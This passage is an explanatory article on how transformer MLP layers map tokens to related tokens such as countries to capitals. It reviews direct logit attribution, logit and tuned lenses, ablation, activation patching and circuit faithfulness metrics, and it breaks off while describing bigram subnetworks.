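# How transformer MLP layers map tokens to related tokens: evidence from direct logit attribution, patching and ablation

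## What does it mean for an MLP layer to map one token to another?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and gives every entry in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. It alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, while MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks or FFNs, process each position separately. MLP layers hold two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster et al., 2020).

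Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is", a trained model can continue with "Warsaw". That word isn't in the prompt, so the model's weights must link "Poland" to "Warsaw". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, have traced a good part of such links to the MLP layers.

### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of Poland is" makes five tokens in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The tokenizer splits rarer names into several tokens, such as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" for Pietro Mennea, an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). In the Poland example, the mapping goes from the trigger token, "Poland", to the target token, "Warsaw".

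An embedding matrix then supplies one vector for each token, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. The vector has from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

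Five tokens give five residual streams, side by side. In each block of the model the attention layer acts first. It has several attention heads, and each head computes, for a given position, how much weight to put on that position and on every earlier one. It takes the vectors found there, transforms them, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream at the current position. Later positions are out of reach. The MLP layer acts next, on one position at a time. With $x$ for the stream at one position as it enters the block, the two steps are

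$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and the streams before it}), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream at the position of "is" into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out as one term for the embedding, one for every attention head and one for every MLP layer, and direct logit attribution consists of reading off those terms. (A normalisation step rescales the stream before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed.)

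Researchers can apply the unembedding at an intermediate layer to see which token leads there. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They asked for the capital of Poland after one worked example about another country. At the last position, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They attribute the switch to layer 19's MLP. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found the same order in the 12-layer GPT-2 small, where the country's name becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

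### The MLP output as a sum over neurons

The MLP layer in the original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, the function sets every negative number to zero, and the second matrix reduces the result to 512 numbers. The weights are the same at every position but differ between layers. Each of the 2,048 hidden units is a neuron. A hidden layer four times as wide as the residual stream is still typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

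Written neuron by neuron, the same computation is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i + b, \qquad a_i = f(r_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is the read vector of neuron $i$, and its dot product with the input $x$ measures how strongly $x$ points in the direction the neuron responds to. The nonlinear function $f$ turns this dot product, plus a constant $c_i$, into the activation $a_i$. The neuron adds its write vector $w_i$, multiplied by $a_i$, to the residual stream. The input changes $a_i$ but not $w_i$. The vector $b$ is also constant.

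Neuron $i$ directly adds $a_i (w_i \cdot u_t)$ to the logit of token $t$, where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ is its write vector and $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. For example, if the write vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the unembedding vector for "Warsaw" and 0.5 with the one for "Poland", a neuron with an activation of 2 adds 3 to the "Warsaw" logit and 1 to the "Poland" logit. This raises the "Warsaw" logit by 2 relative to the "Poland" logit. Computing $w_i \cdot u_t$ for the whole vocabulary, known as vocabulary projection, gives a ranked list of the tokens that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

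An MLP layer maps a trigger token to a target token when information about the trigger in its input leads it to add a vector that raises the target's logit. The vector can raise the logit directly, through the unembedding, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. A single neuron could implement the mapping if its read vector matched the trigger and its write vector pointed towards the target. A layer can also do this without such a neuron, by combining the outputs of several neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. At every layer, the token ranked highest by the summed output differed from the token ranked highest by each individual neuron in at least 68% of cases.

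Recent models mostly have a different MLP layer. Noam Shazeer proposed several gated versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. A gated neuron has two read vectors, a gate vector $g_i$ and an input vector $r_i$, and its activation is a product:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(r_i \cdot x).$$

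The function $\sigma$ is a smooth variant of ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, each with one write vector. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) study Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* and note that the gate's value is mostly positive. The second factor can take either sign, so a neuron can have a clearly negative activation even when its gate is open. It then suppresses the tokens that its vocabulary projection ranks highest. Much of the evidence on token mappings comes from GPT-2, which has the older, ungated layer, so anyone applying a claim about single neurons to a newer model must account for the extra read vector.

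### Five kinds of mapping

The word "mapping" covers several things in this literature, and they ask different amounts of an MLP layer.

The simplest kind of mapping is from the current token to a likely next token. For example, "Obama" is a good guess after "Barack", whatever came before. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) call a next-token guess that depends only on the current token a bigram prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can learn only bigram predictions, and that every larger transformer still contains this direct path. An MLP layer is therefore never the only possible source of a bigram prediction, although Chang and Bergen find that the weights sufficient for making one are concentrated in the first MLP layer, MLP0.

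A second kind of mapping goes from a word to one of its inflected forms. Merullo and colleagues gave their models the text "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I" and looked for "abolished". They left out verbs whose present and past forms begin with the same token, because a model could start the answer by copying that token. The two words in each remaining pair are different vocabulary entries, so their shared spelling helps the model only if training has built the connection into the weights.

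Mapping a country to its capital, such as "Poland" to "Warsaw" or "China" to "Beijing", is the standard example of a relation between two things in the world. Importantly, each country in the test sets has one capital, and each capital belongs to one country.

Mapping a name to an attribute is a looser case of mapping one token to another. In "Beats Music is owned by", an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues, the target is "Apple". The trigger, "Beats Music", is more than one word. It also has no single target, since a company has a founder, a home city and a line of business as well as an owner, so the right one depends on the words "is owned by".

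Finally, an opening mark needs a closing mark, as "(" needs ")". The pair is trivial to store, but the case is hard because any amount of text can stand between the two marks, and the model must predict the closing one at the right point. An MLP layer may not be necessary for this. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLP can learn patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability of C. With "(" as A and ")" as C, such a pattern gives the model a crude way to close a bracket.

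### Lookup or shared offset

An MLP layer could hold the link between a country and its capital through two candidate mechanisms, which differ in what the layer's output contains.

The lookup hypothesis treats the layer as a table. It builds on work by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, who described read vectors as keys, which detect patterns in the input, and write vectors as values, which promote the tokens likely to follow. On this account, one neuron or small group of neurons responds to Poland and writes a vector that promotes "Warsaw", and another responds to China and promotes "Beijing". Because the layer stores each pair separately, it needs more capacity to store more pairs, but it can store any pair, whether or not the pairs follow a common pattern.

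Under the shared-offset hypothesis, an MLP layer needs only one vector for the whole relation. The idea predates transformers. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and colleagues represented each word by a single vector and found that Paris − France + Italy is close to Rome. The difference between a capital's vector and its country's was roughly the same for different countries. If this also holds inside a transformer, an MLP layer can turn any country's vector into its capital's by adding that difference.

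An MLP layer can promote the right capital by adding a vector that is the same for every country. Suppose that the unembedding vectors satisfy $u_{\text{Warsaw}} \approx u_{\text{Poland}} + d$ and $u_{\text{Beijing}} \approx u_{\text{China}} + d$, with the same $d$ in both. A residual stream $x$ that represents China has a large dot product with $u_{\text{China}}$, so "Beijing" already ranks above "Warsaw", though below "China". The MLP layer then adds a vector $v$ that points along $d$, which raises the logit of every capital by $v \cdot d$ relative to that of its country. If $v$ favours no particular country, the order among the capitals doesn't change. If $v$ is also large enough, "Beijing" passes "China" and has the highest logit. The MLP output only has to supply the "capital of" relation, because the residual stream already represents the country.

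The two hypotheses make different predictions when a researcher takes the MLP output computed for Poland and inserts it into another prompt, at a point where the residual stream represents China. Under the lookup hypothesis, the inserted vector encodes "Warsaw", so "Warsaw" should rise in the model's predictions. Under the shared-offset hypothesis, "Beijing" should rise instead, as it did when Merullo and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Medium. Inserting a precomputed output bypasses the read vectors, so the test provides evidence about what the layer writes but not about which inputs make it write that. Both names could also rise, if the output for Poland has one part common to all countries and another specific to Warsaw.

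A shared offset also cannot map two different points to the same point, because adding the same vector to both leaves the distance between them unchanged. Germany and Austria have the same official language, but if they start at different points, a shared offset cannot take both exactly to "German", whereas a lookup can. One would therefore expect offsets for one-to-one relations, and Merullo and colleagues report finding the mechanism only in those.

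### Why position matters

In the prompt "The capital of Poland is", an MLP layer at the last position receives only the residual stream at "is". It can act on "Poland" only if an attention head has already moved information about Poland there from the previous position. Without attention, the stream at each position would depend only on that position's own token, so MLP layers could produce only bigram predictions.

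Geva, Bastings and colleagues measured how much the prediction depends on this transfer in the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and in GPT-J (6 billion). When they blocked attention from the last position to the tokens of the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct attribute fell by up to 60%. In GPT-J, the attention and MLP layers within a block run in parallel, so an MLP layer can use attention output only from earlier blocks.

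The mapping can happen before or after attention heads transfer information to the last position. Lv and colleagues describe the later mapping for "The capital of France is", where attention heads carry "France" to the last position and a late MLP layer then adds a component that points from "France" towards "Paris". Geva, Bastings and colleagues describe the earlier mapping, where lower MLP layers add many attributes to the residual stream at the last token of the name and attention heads in higher layers extract the attribute needed to answer the question.

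Attention can also do part of the mapping as it moves information between tokens. Lv and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small whose weights turn the embeddings of countries into the names of some capitals without an MLP layer. How much attention and MLP layers each contribute also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, at the last token of the name, early attention layers contribute more to recalling a fact than the MLP layers do. Two experiments on the same prompt, one changing an MLP output at "Poland" and the other changing it at "is", can therefore give quite different results that are both correct.

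## How do attribution, patching and ablation measure an MLP's part in a prediction?

Each logit is a sum of terms, and direct logit attribution measures the term that comes directly from an MLP layer. It needs only one ordinary run of the model. Ablation and activation patching change the layer's output and compare the predictions before and after, so their results also include the effects of that change on later layers.

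### The layer's own term

Write $o_c$ for the vector that component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the last position, and $e$ for the embedding there. If the unembedding acted on the stream directly, the logit of token $t$ would be

$$u_t \cdot \Big(e + \sum_c o_c\Big) = u_t \cdot e + \sum_c u_t \cdot o_c ,$$

and component $c$ would contribute $u_t \cdot o_c$. In practice a normalisation step comes first. GPT-2's version subtracts the mean of the stream's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Only the division causes trouble, because the standard deviation depends on all the components at once. Ferrando and colleagues note that the whole step becomes linear, up to a constant, if one treats the standard deviation as fixed. Researchers therefore take the value $s$ that occurred in the run, fold the other operations into $u_t$,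 and define

$$\text{DLA}_c(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot o_c}{s}.$$

A single logit is hard to interpret, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A layer that adds 5 to the "Warsaw" logit doesn't make "Warsaw" more likely if it also adds 5 to all the others. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, correct for this by subtracting the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from $u_t$. More often, researchers attribute the difference between the token's logit and that of one rival token, replacing $u_t$ with, for example, $u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}}$.

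The choice of rival token determines what the attribution measures. It measures how far the layer moves the prediction from the country to its capital when the rival is "Poland", and how far the layer favours the right capital over a wrong one when the rival is "Beijing". A layer that adds the same offset for every country would have a large attribution against "Poland" and almost none against "Beijing".

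The logit difference between two tokens is also unaffected by other words that compete with both. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a drink to". The next word should be the other name, "Mary". The right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time. Yet the right name's probability averaged only 49%, presumably because much of the rest went to words that aren't names. The probability alone doesn't separate the model's choice between the two names from its choice between a name and some other word.

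For a worked example, take a residual stream with only two entries. Let the unembedding vector be (0, 1) for "Warsaw" and (1, 0) for "Poland", so that their difference is (−1, 1). Two neurons of the MLP layer are active:

| | Activation | Write vector | Vector added to the stream | Contribution to Warsaw minus Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | (−0.5, 1) | (−1, 2) | 3.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 |
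| Whole layer | | | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 |

If the normalisation scale is 2, the layer's direct logit attribution is 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. Only 2.0 of neuron 1's 3.0 comes from raising the "Warsaw" logit. The other 1.0 comes from lowering the "Poland" logit, so measuring the "Warsaw" logit alone would miss it.

Holding the scale fixed introduces an error. Suppose the model divides by the root mean square of the entries, as Llama 2 does, and the final stream is (2, 2), which has a root mean square of 2 and gives the two tokens equal logits. Without the layer's output, the stream would be (3, 0.5), with a root mean square of about 2.15, and "Poland" would lead by 2.5 / 2.15, or about 1.16. Removing the layer would lower the logit of "Warsaw" by about 1.16 relative to that of "Poland", whereas direct logit attribution gives 1.25. The error is small here, but it can grow when one component makes up much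 of the stream.

A larger limitation is that direct logit attribution leaves out an MLP layer's effects through later layers, as Chen and colleagues also note. This matters most for MLP layers at earlier positions. In "The capital of Poland is", an MLP layer's output at "Poland" can affect the logits at "is" only through an attention head, so its direct logit attribution for "Warsaw" is zero, however much it contributes to that answer.

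### Logit lens and tuned lens

Applying the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer gives the running total of the terms up to that point. Researchers call this the logit lens, a name the blogger nostalgebraist gave it in 2020. Merullo and colleagues used it to see "Poland" give way to "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium. If one divides by the same scale throughout, an MLP layer's direct logit attribution equals the change in the reading from just before the layer to just after it.

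The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its later layers. Those layers normally change the residual stream a lot, and in some models the lens produces implausible tokens, according to Ferrando and colleagues. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this by training a correction for each layer. It multiplies the stream by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector, and then applies the unembedding. Training adjusts the matrix and vector to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

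The correction improves predictions but makes the reading harder to interpret. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that a trained map may use any correlate of the final answer in the stream, including information that the model's own later layers don't use in that way. Their alternative keeps the later MLP layers running and replaces only the later attention outputs at the last position, each with a trained constant. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, this lens's loss relative to the model's own prediction fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer. Its predictions also followed the model's more closely than the tuned lens's did when Li and Janson altered the stream. The result suggests that after about layer 35 the last position needs very little more information from earlier positions, and that the MLP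 layers can do most of the remaining computation by themselves.

### What to put in place of the output

To ablate an MLP layer, one has to replace its output with something, and the choice of replacement changes what the experiment measures.

| Ablation | Replacement for the layer's output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the layer adds nothing? |
| Mean | The average output over a reference set of prompts | How much depends on what sets this prompt apart from the others in the set? |
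| Resample | The output from another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if the layer responds to a different prompt? |
| Counterfactual | The output from a matched prompt that differs in a chosen respect | How much depends on the layer's response to that one difference? |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage on average | How well can the model do if this layer provides no information about the prompt? |

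Zero ablation is the simplest form of ablation, but zero is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, and suggest that later components may rely on the average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

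Mean ablation can miss an MLP layer's part in relations such as country to capital. Suppose a layer adds the same offset for every country, and a researcher averages its output over many questions about capitals. The average is then the offset itself, so replacing the layer's output with it would leave the prediction almost intact. Zero ablation would remove the offset and could change the answer from "Warsaw" back to "Poland". Both results would be correct, because the layer provides the relation but no information about which country is in the prompt. A researcher who ran only the mean ablation might wrongly conclude that the layer does nothing.

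Resampling has a different problem. If the replacement comes from a prompt about China, the model loses what the layer wrote about Poland and also receives information about China, which is wrong for this prompt. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only deletion is evidence about what the layer normally contributes. Spoofing includes cases where the replacement contradicts the rest of the stream, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

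Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing as small as possible. They replace the output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction for prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the two. No formula gives $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

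Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or MLP layer at a time. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 11% of that from zero ablation. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant, so its lower loss was expected, but the size of the gap is more informative. By their argument, all the excess loss comes from spoofing, so most of the damage in an ordinary ablation may reflect disrupted processing in later layers instead of lost information.

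The choice of ablation also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a reference, because activations from a closely matched prompt conflict little with the rest of the residual stream. Optimal ablation gave the most similar ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. These results come from one task in one small model, but they are a good reason not to rank MLP layers by zero ablation alone. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can miss the MLP's contribution if one offset works for every country, because gradient descent can find that offset and use it as the constant.

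### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value it had on a second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is", and the researcher saves the activations. Next, the model processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The capital of China is". Finally, it processes the corrupted prompt again, with one component's output overwritten by the value saved from the clean run. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

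The usual score is the share of the clean logit difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If "Warsaw" leads "Beijing" by 4 in the clean run, trails by 4 in the corrupted run and leads by 2 after the patch, the score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the probability of "Warsaw", partly because the probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run already gives "Warsaw" a probability near zero, a harmful component can't lower that probability much further, but the component can still lower the logit.

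One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call clean-into-corrupted patching denoising. Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether that output is necessary to keep the behaviour. They warn that neither result implies the other.

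The choice of prompts determines which part of the computation a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model continues with "Rome". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre in the corrupted prompt reveals components that process the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian reveals components that represent the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" reveals components that select the attribute. A component that behaves identically on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if it is essential to the prediction. So patching between prompts about Poland and China, like mean ablation, can't detect an offset that is the same for both countries. Detecting it would require changing the relation, for example by asking for the language instead of the capital.

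Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, because the model recomputes every later layer from the changed stream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the direct effect. Applied to the path from an MLP layer to the logits, it works as follows. The model processes the clean prompt, and all later layers receive the MLP layer's clean output. Only in the sum that goes to the unembedding does the researcher replace that output with the corrupted one. The later layers then behave exactly as in the clean run. If the normalisation scale also stays fixed, the difference between "Warsaw" and "Beijing" falls by

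$$\frac{(o_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Beijing}})}{s},$$

which is the layer's direct logit attribution on the clean prompt minus the attribution of its corrupted output. The two methods thus measure the same route against different baselines. Direct logit attribution compares the layer's output with zero, and path patching compares it with the output for another prompt.

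Which paths count as direct depends on the study. Wang and colleagues were interested in attention heads, so they held the other heads fixed but let a head's effect pass through MLP layers. Some of a head's "direct" effect may therefore come from an MLP layer that reads the head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related ambiguity. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching can tell these arrangements apart, unlike ordinary patching of A and B.

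### Necessary, sufficient and redundant components

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate necessity and sufficiency with an invented circuit that continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in a later MLP layer activates on the combination of the two words and promotes "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising any one of the embeddings, the head or the neuron breaks the prediction, so all of them are necessary. Of these, only denoising the neuron restores the prediction. Restoring the head alone brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" alone does the reverse. Denoising the neuron works because its saved activation already reflects the clean values of everything before it. A successful denoising patch at an MLP layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer does the mapping. An earlier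 component may have done it, and the MLP layer only passed the result along.

Redundancy creates the opposite problem. Suppose "Poland" would lead "Warsaw" by 2 without two particular neurons, and each neuron adds 3 in favour of "Warsaw". With both neurons active, "Warsaw" leads by 4. With either one ablated, "Warsaw" still leads by 1, so a researcher who counts correct answers would conclude that neither neuron matters. Ablating both makes the model answer "Poland".

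In this example, the logit difference would have revealed each neuron's part, since it falls from 4 to 1. But the logit difference also fails if the neurons act through a later component that responds as strongly to one of them as to both, because ablating one neuron then changes no logit. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this case as an OR gate. Noising either neuron has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer, so denoising is more informative here. Noising is more informative when both parts are needed together, as in the Nobel circuit. An ablation without effect proves little until researchers have also ablated the likely substitutes. Later components may also change their behaviour to compensate for the ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

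Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with whole MLP layers. GPT-2 small still did well on the Mary-and-John task when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it couldn't do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The joint result shows that the model needs at least some of these later layers, which the single-layer results alone could have hidden. It doesn't show that the layers help to choose the name, because removing eleven of them at once could disrupt almost anything the model does. Wang and colleagues left that question to future work.

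For these reasons *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking for four results together: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the proposed mechanism should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to prompts not used to find the mechanism. Experiments on single MLP layers or neurons often meet only part of this standard. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpreting reward models, reserves zero ablation for cases where there is no suitable second prompt, and cautions that it puts the model in a state outside its normal range.

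### How far scores depend on the method

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the corruption method matters for MLP layers. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL, they corrupted each prompt either by adding random noise to the embeddings of the name or by swapping the name for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They then restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the name, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped names. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

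They recommend swapping names because noise may put the model in a state that did not occur in training. Their evidence for this explanation is tentative and comes from attention heads in a different task. Noise does not always make MLP effects look more concentrated than swapping does, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the reverse was true. Patching several layers together also produced a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of single layers. A published peak at certain MLP layers therefore depends on the corruption method and the number of layers patched, as well as on the model.

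The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and sometimes the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. To test it, they usually ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the model's performance survives, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

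- the size of the components, from whole layers down to neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found no two that made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the Mary-and-John task. In the original test, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This score rose above 100% or fell below zero under other reasonable methods. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.

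The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after computing the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. In the real data, averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. The 87% comes from averages over prompts, which hide large errors on individual ones.

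Miller and colleagues also tested a factual recall circuit that links athletes to their sports in Pythia 2.8B, an open model. The model chooses among football, baseball and basketball, so guessing yields 33%. The circuit did far better when they replaced everything outside it with average activations than when they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. With the other-sport activations, it answered none of the questions correctly, because the replacements promoted the wrong sport. They point out that this doesn't refute the original finding, because the original study aimed to locate the recall of the fact, not to describe the complete circuit.

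Greater care can't entirely remove this dependence, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. In one of them, a connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three automated search methods recovered the correct circuit once it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. For the Mary-and-John task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for studying the choice between names.

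Other circuits have scores that are even harder to interpret. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would mean that the circuit matches the model. This circuit far outperforms the model, so it describes the model poorly.

The field has since tried to standardise the tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks and the counterfactual prompt for each example. It covers GPT-2 small and three newer models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

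$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, and measure it for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

They also use separate scores for two aims that earlier studies had often mixed. One rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other measures the average distance between $f$ and 1, where 0 is perfect, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. On the second score, a random circuit gets about 0.75 for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The best methods, which include exact patching of every connection and faster approximations based on gradients, get 0.02 or 0.03. Exact patching did much worse on the same task in Qwen 2.5, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they could run it on only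 a few examples, and because the effects of ablating connections one by one may not predict the effect of ablating many together, which is the redundancy problem again.

The benchmark doesn't settle which ablation is best. When Mueller and colleagues searched for the GPT-2 small circuit with one of the gradient methods, counterfactual ablation led to a distance of 0.03, against 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for optimal ablation. But they also used counterfactual ablation to evaluate every circuit, and they acknowledge that this favours circuits found in the same way. They also trained the optimal constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson had trained the two together. These results are therefore compatible with Li and Janson's. The benchmark does provide a common definition of the task, so scores from different methods can be compared. Teams have already used it to improve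 on the first results. In a competition later that year, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

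## What does the first MLP layer do with the current token?

MLP0 runs before the model has combined much information from different positions. Its input is the current token's embedding plus whatever the first attention layer has added from earlier tokens. If that addition is small, MLP0 gives nearly the same output every time a token appears, so it acts as a second embedding table.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of an attention head in GPT-2 small, adopts this view. It defines a token's "effective embedding" as what the model computes up to and including MLP0 with attention switched off, so the result depends only on the token itself. Subtracting the original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers therefore don't need the original embedding, as long as they receive the first block's output.

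One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. Before normalisation, the direct path from embedding to logits then gives token $b$ after token $a$ the score $e_b \cdot e_a$, which is also the score of $a$ after $b$. For example, "Obama" after "Barack" would score the same as "Barack" after "Obama". Real text isn't symmetric, so the layers in between have to correct for this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models have two separate matrices, and Chang and Bergen found that MLP0 has a similar role in them.

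### Which weights suffice for bigram predictions

Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest set of weights that lets a trained model make bigram predictions. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. Their method freezes the model's weights and multiplies each one by a mask value between 0 and 1. Training changes only the mask, so as to minimise

$$\text{Loss} = \text{CrossEntropy}(P, M) + \lambda\, \bar{m}.$$

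Here $P$ is the bigram distribution, $M$ is the masked model's prediction and $\bar{m}$ is the average mask value. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the mask to remove more weights. As training proceeds, the function that produces the mask becomes steeper, until nearly every mask value is close to 0 or 1. The weights with a mask value of 1 form the bigram subnetwork, and all others become zero. The mask doesn't cover the embedding, unembedding or normalisation parameters.

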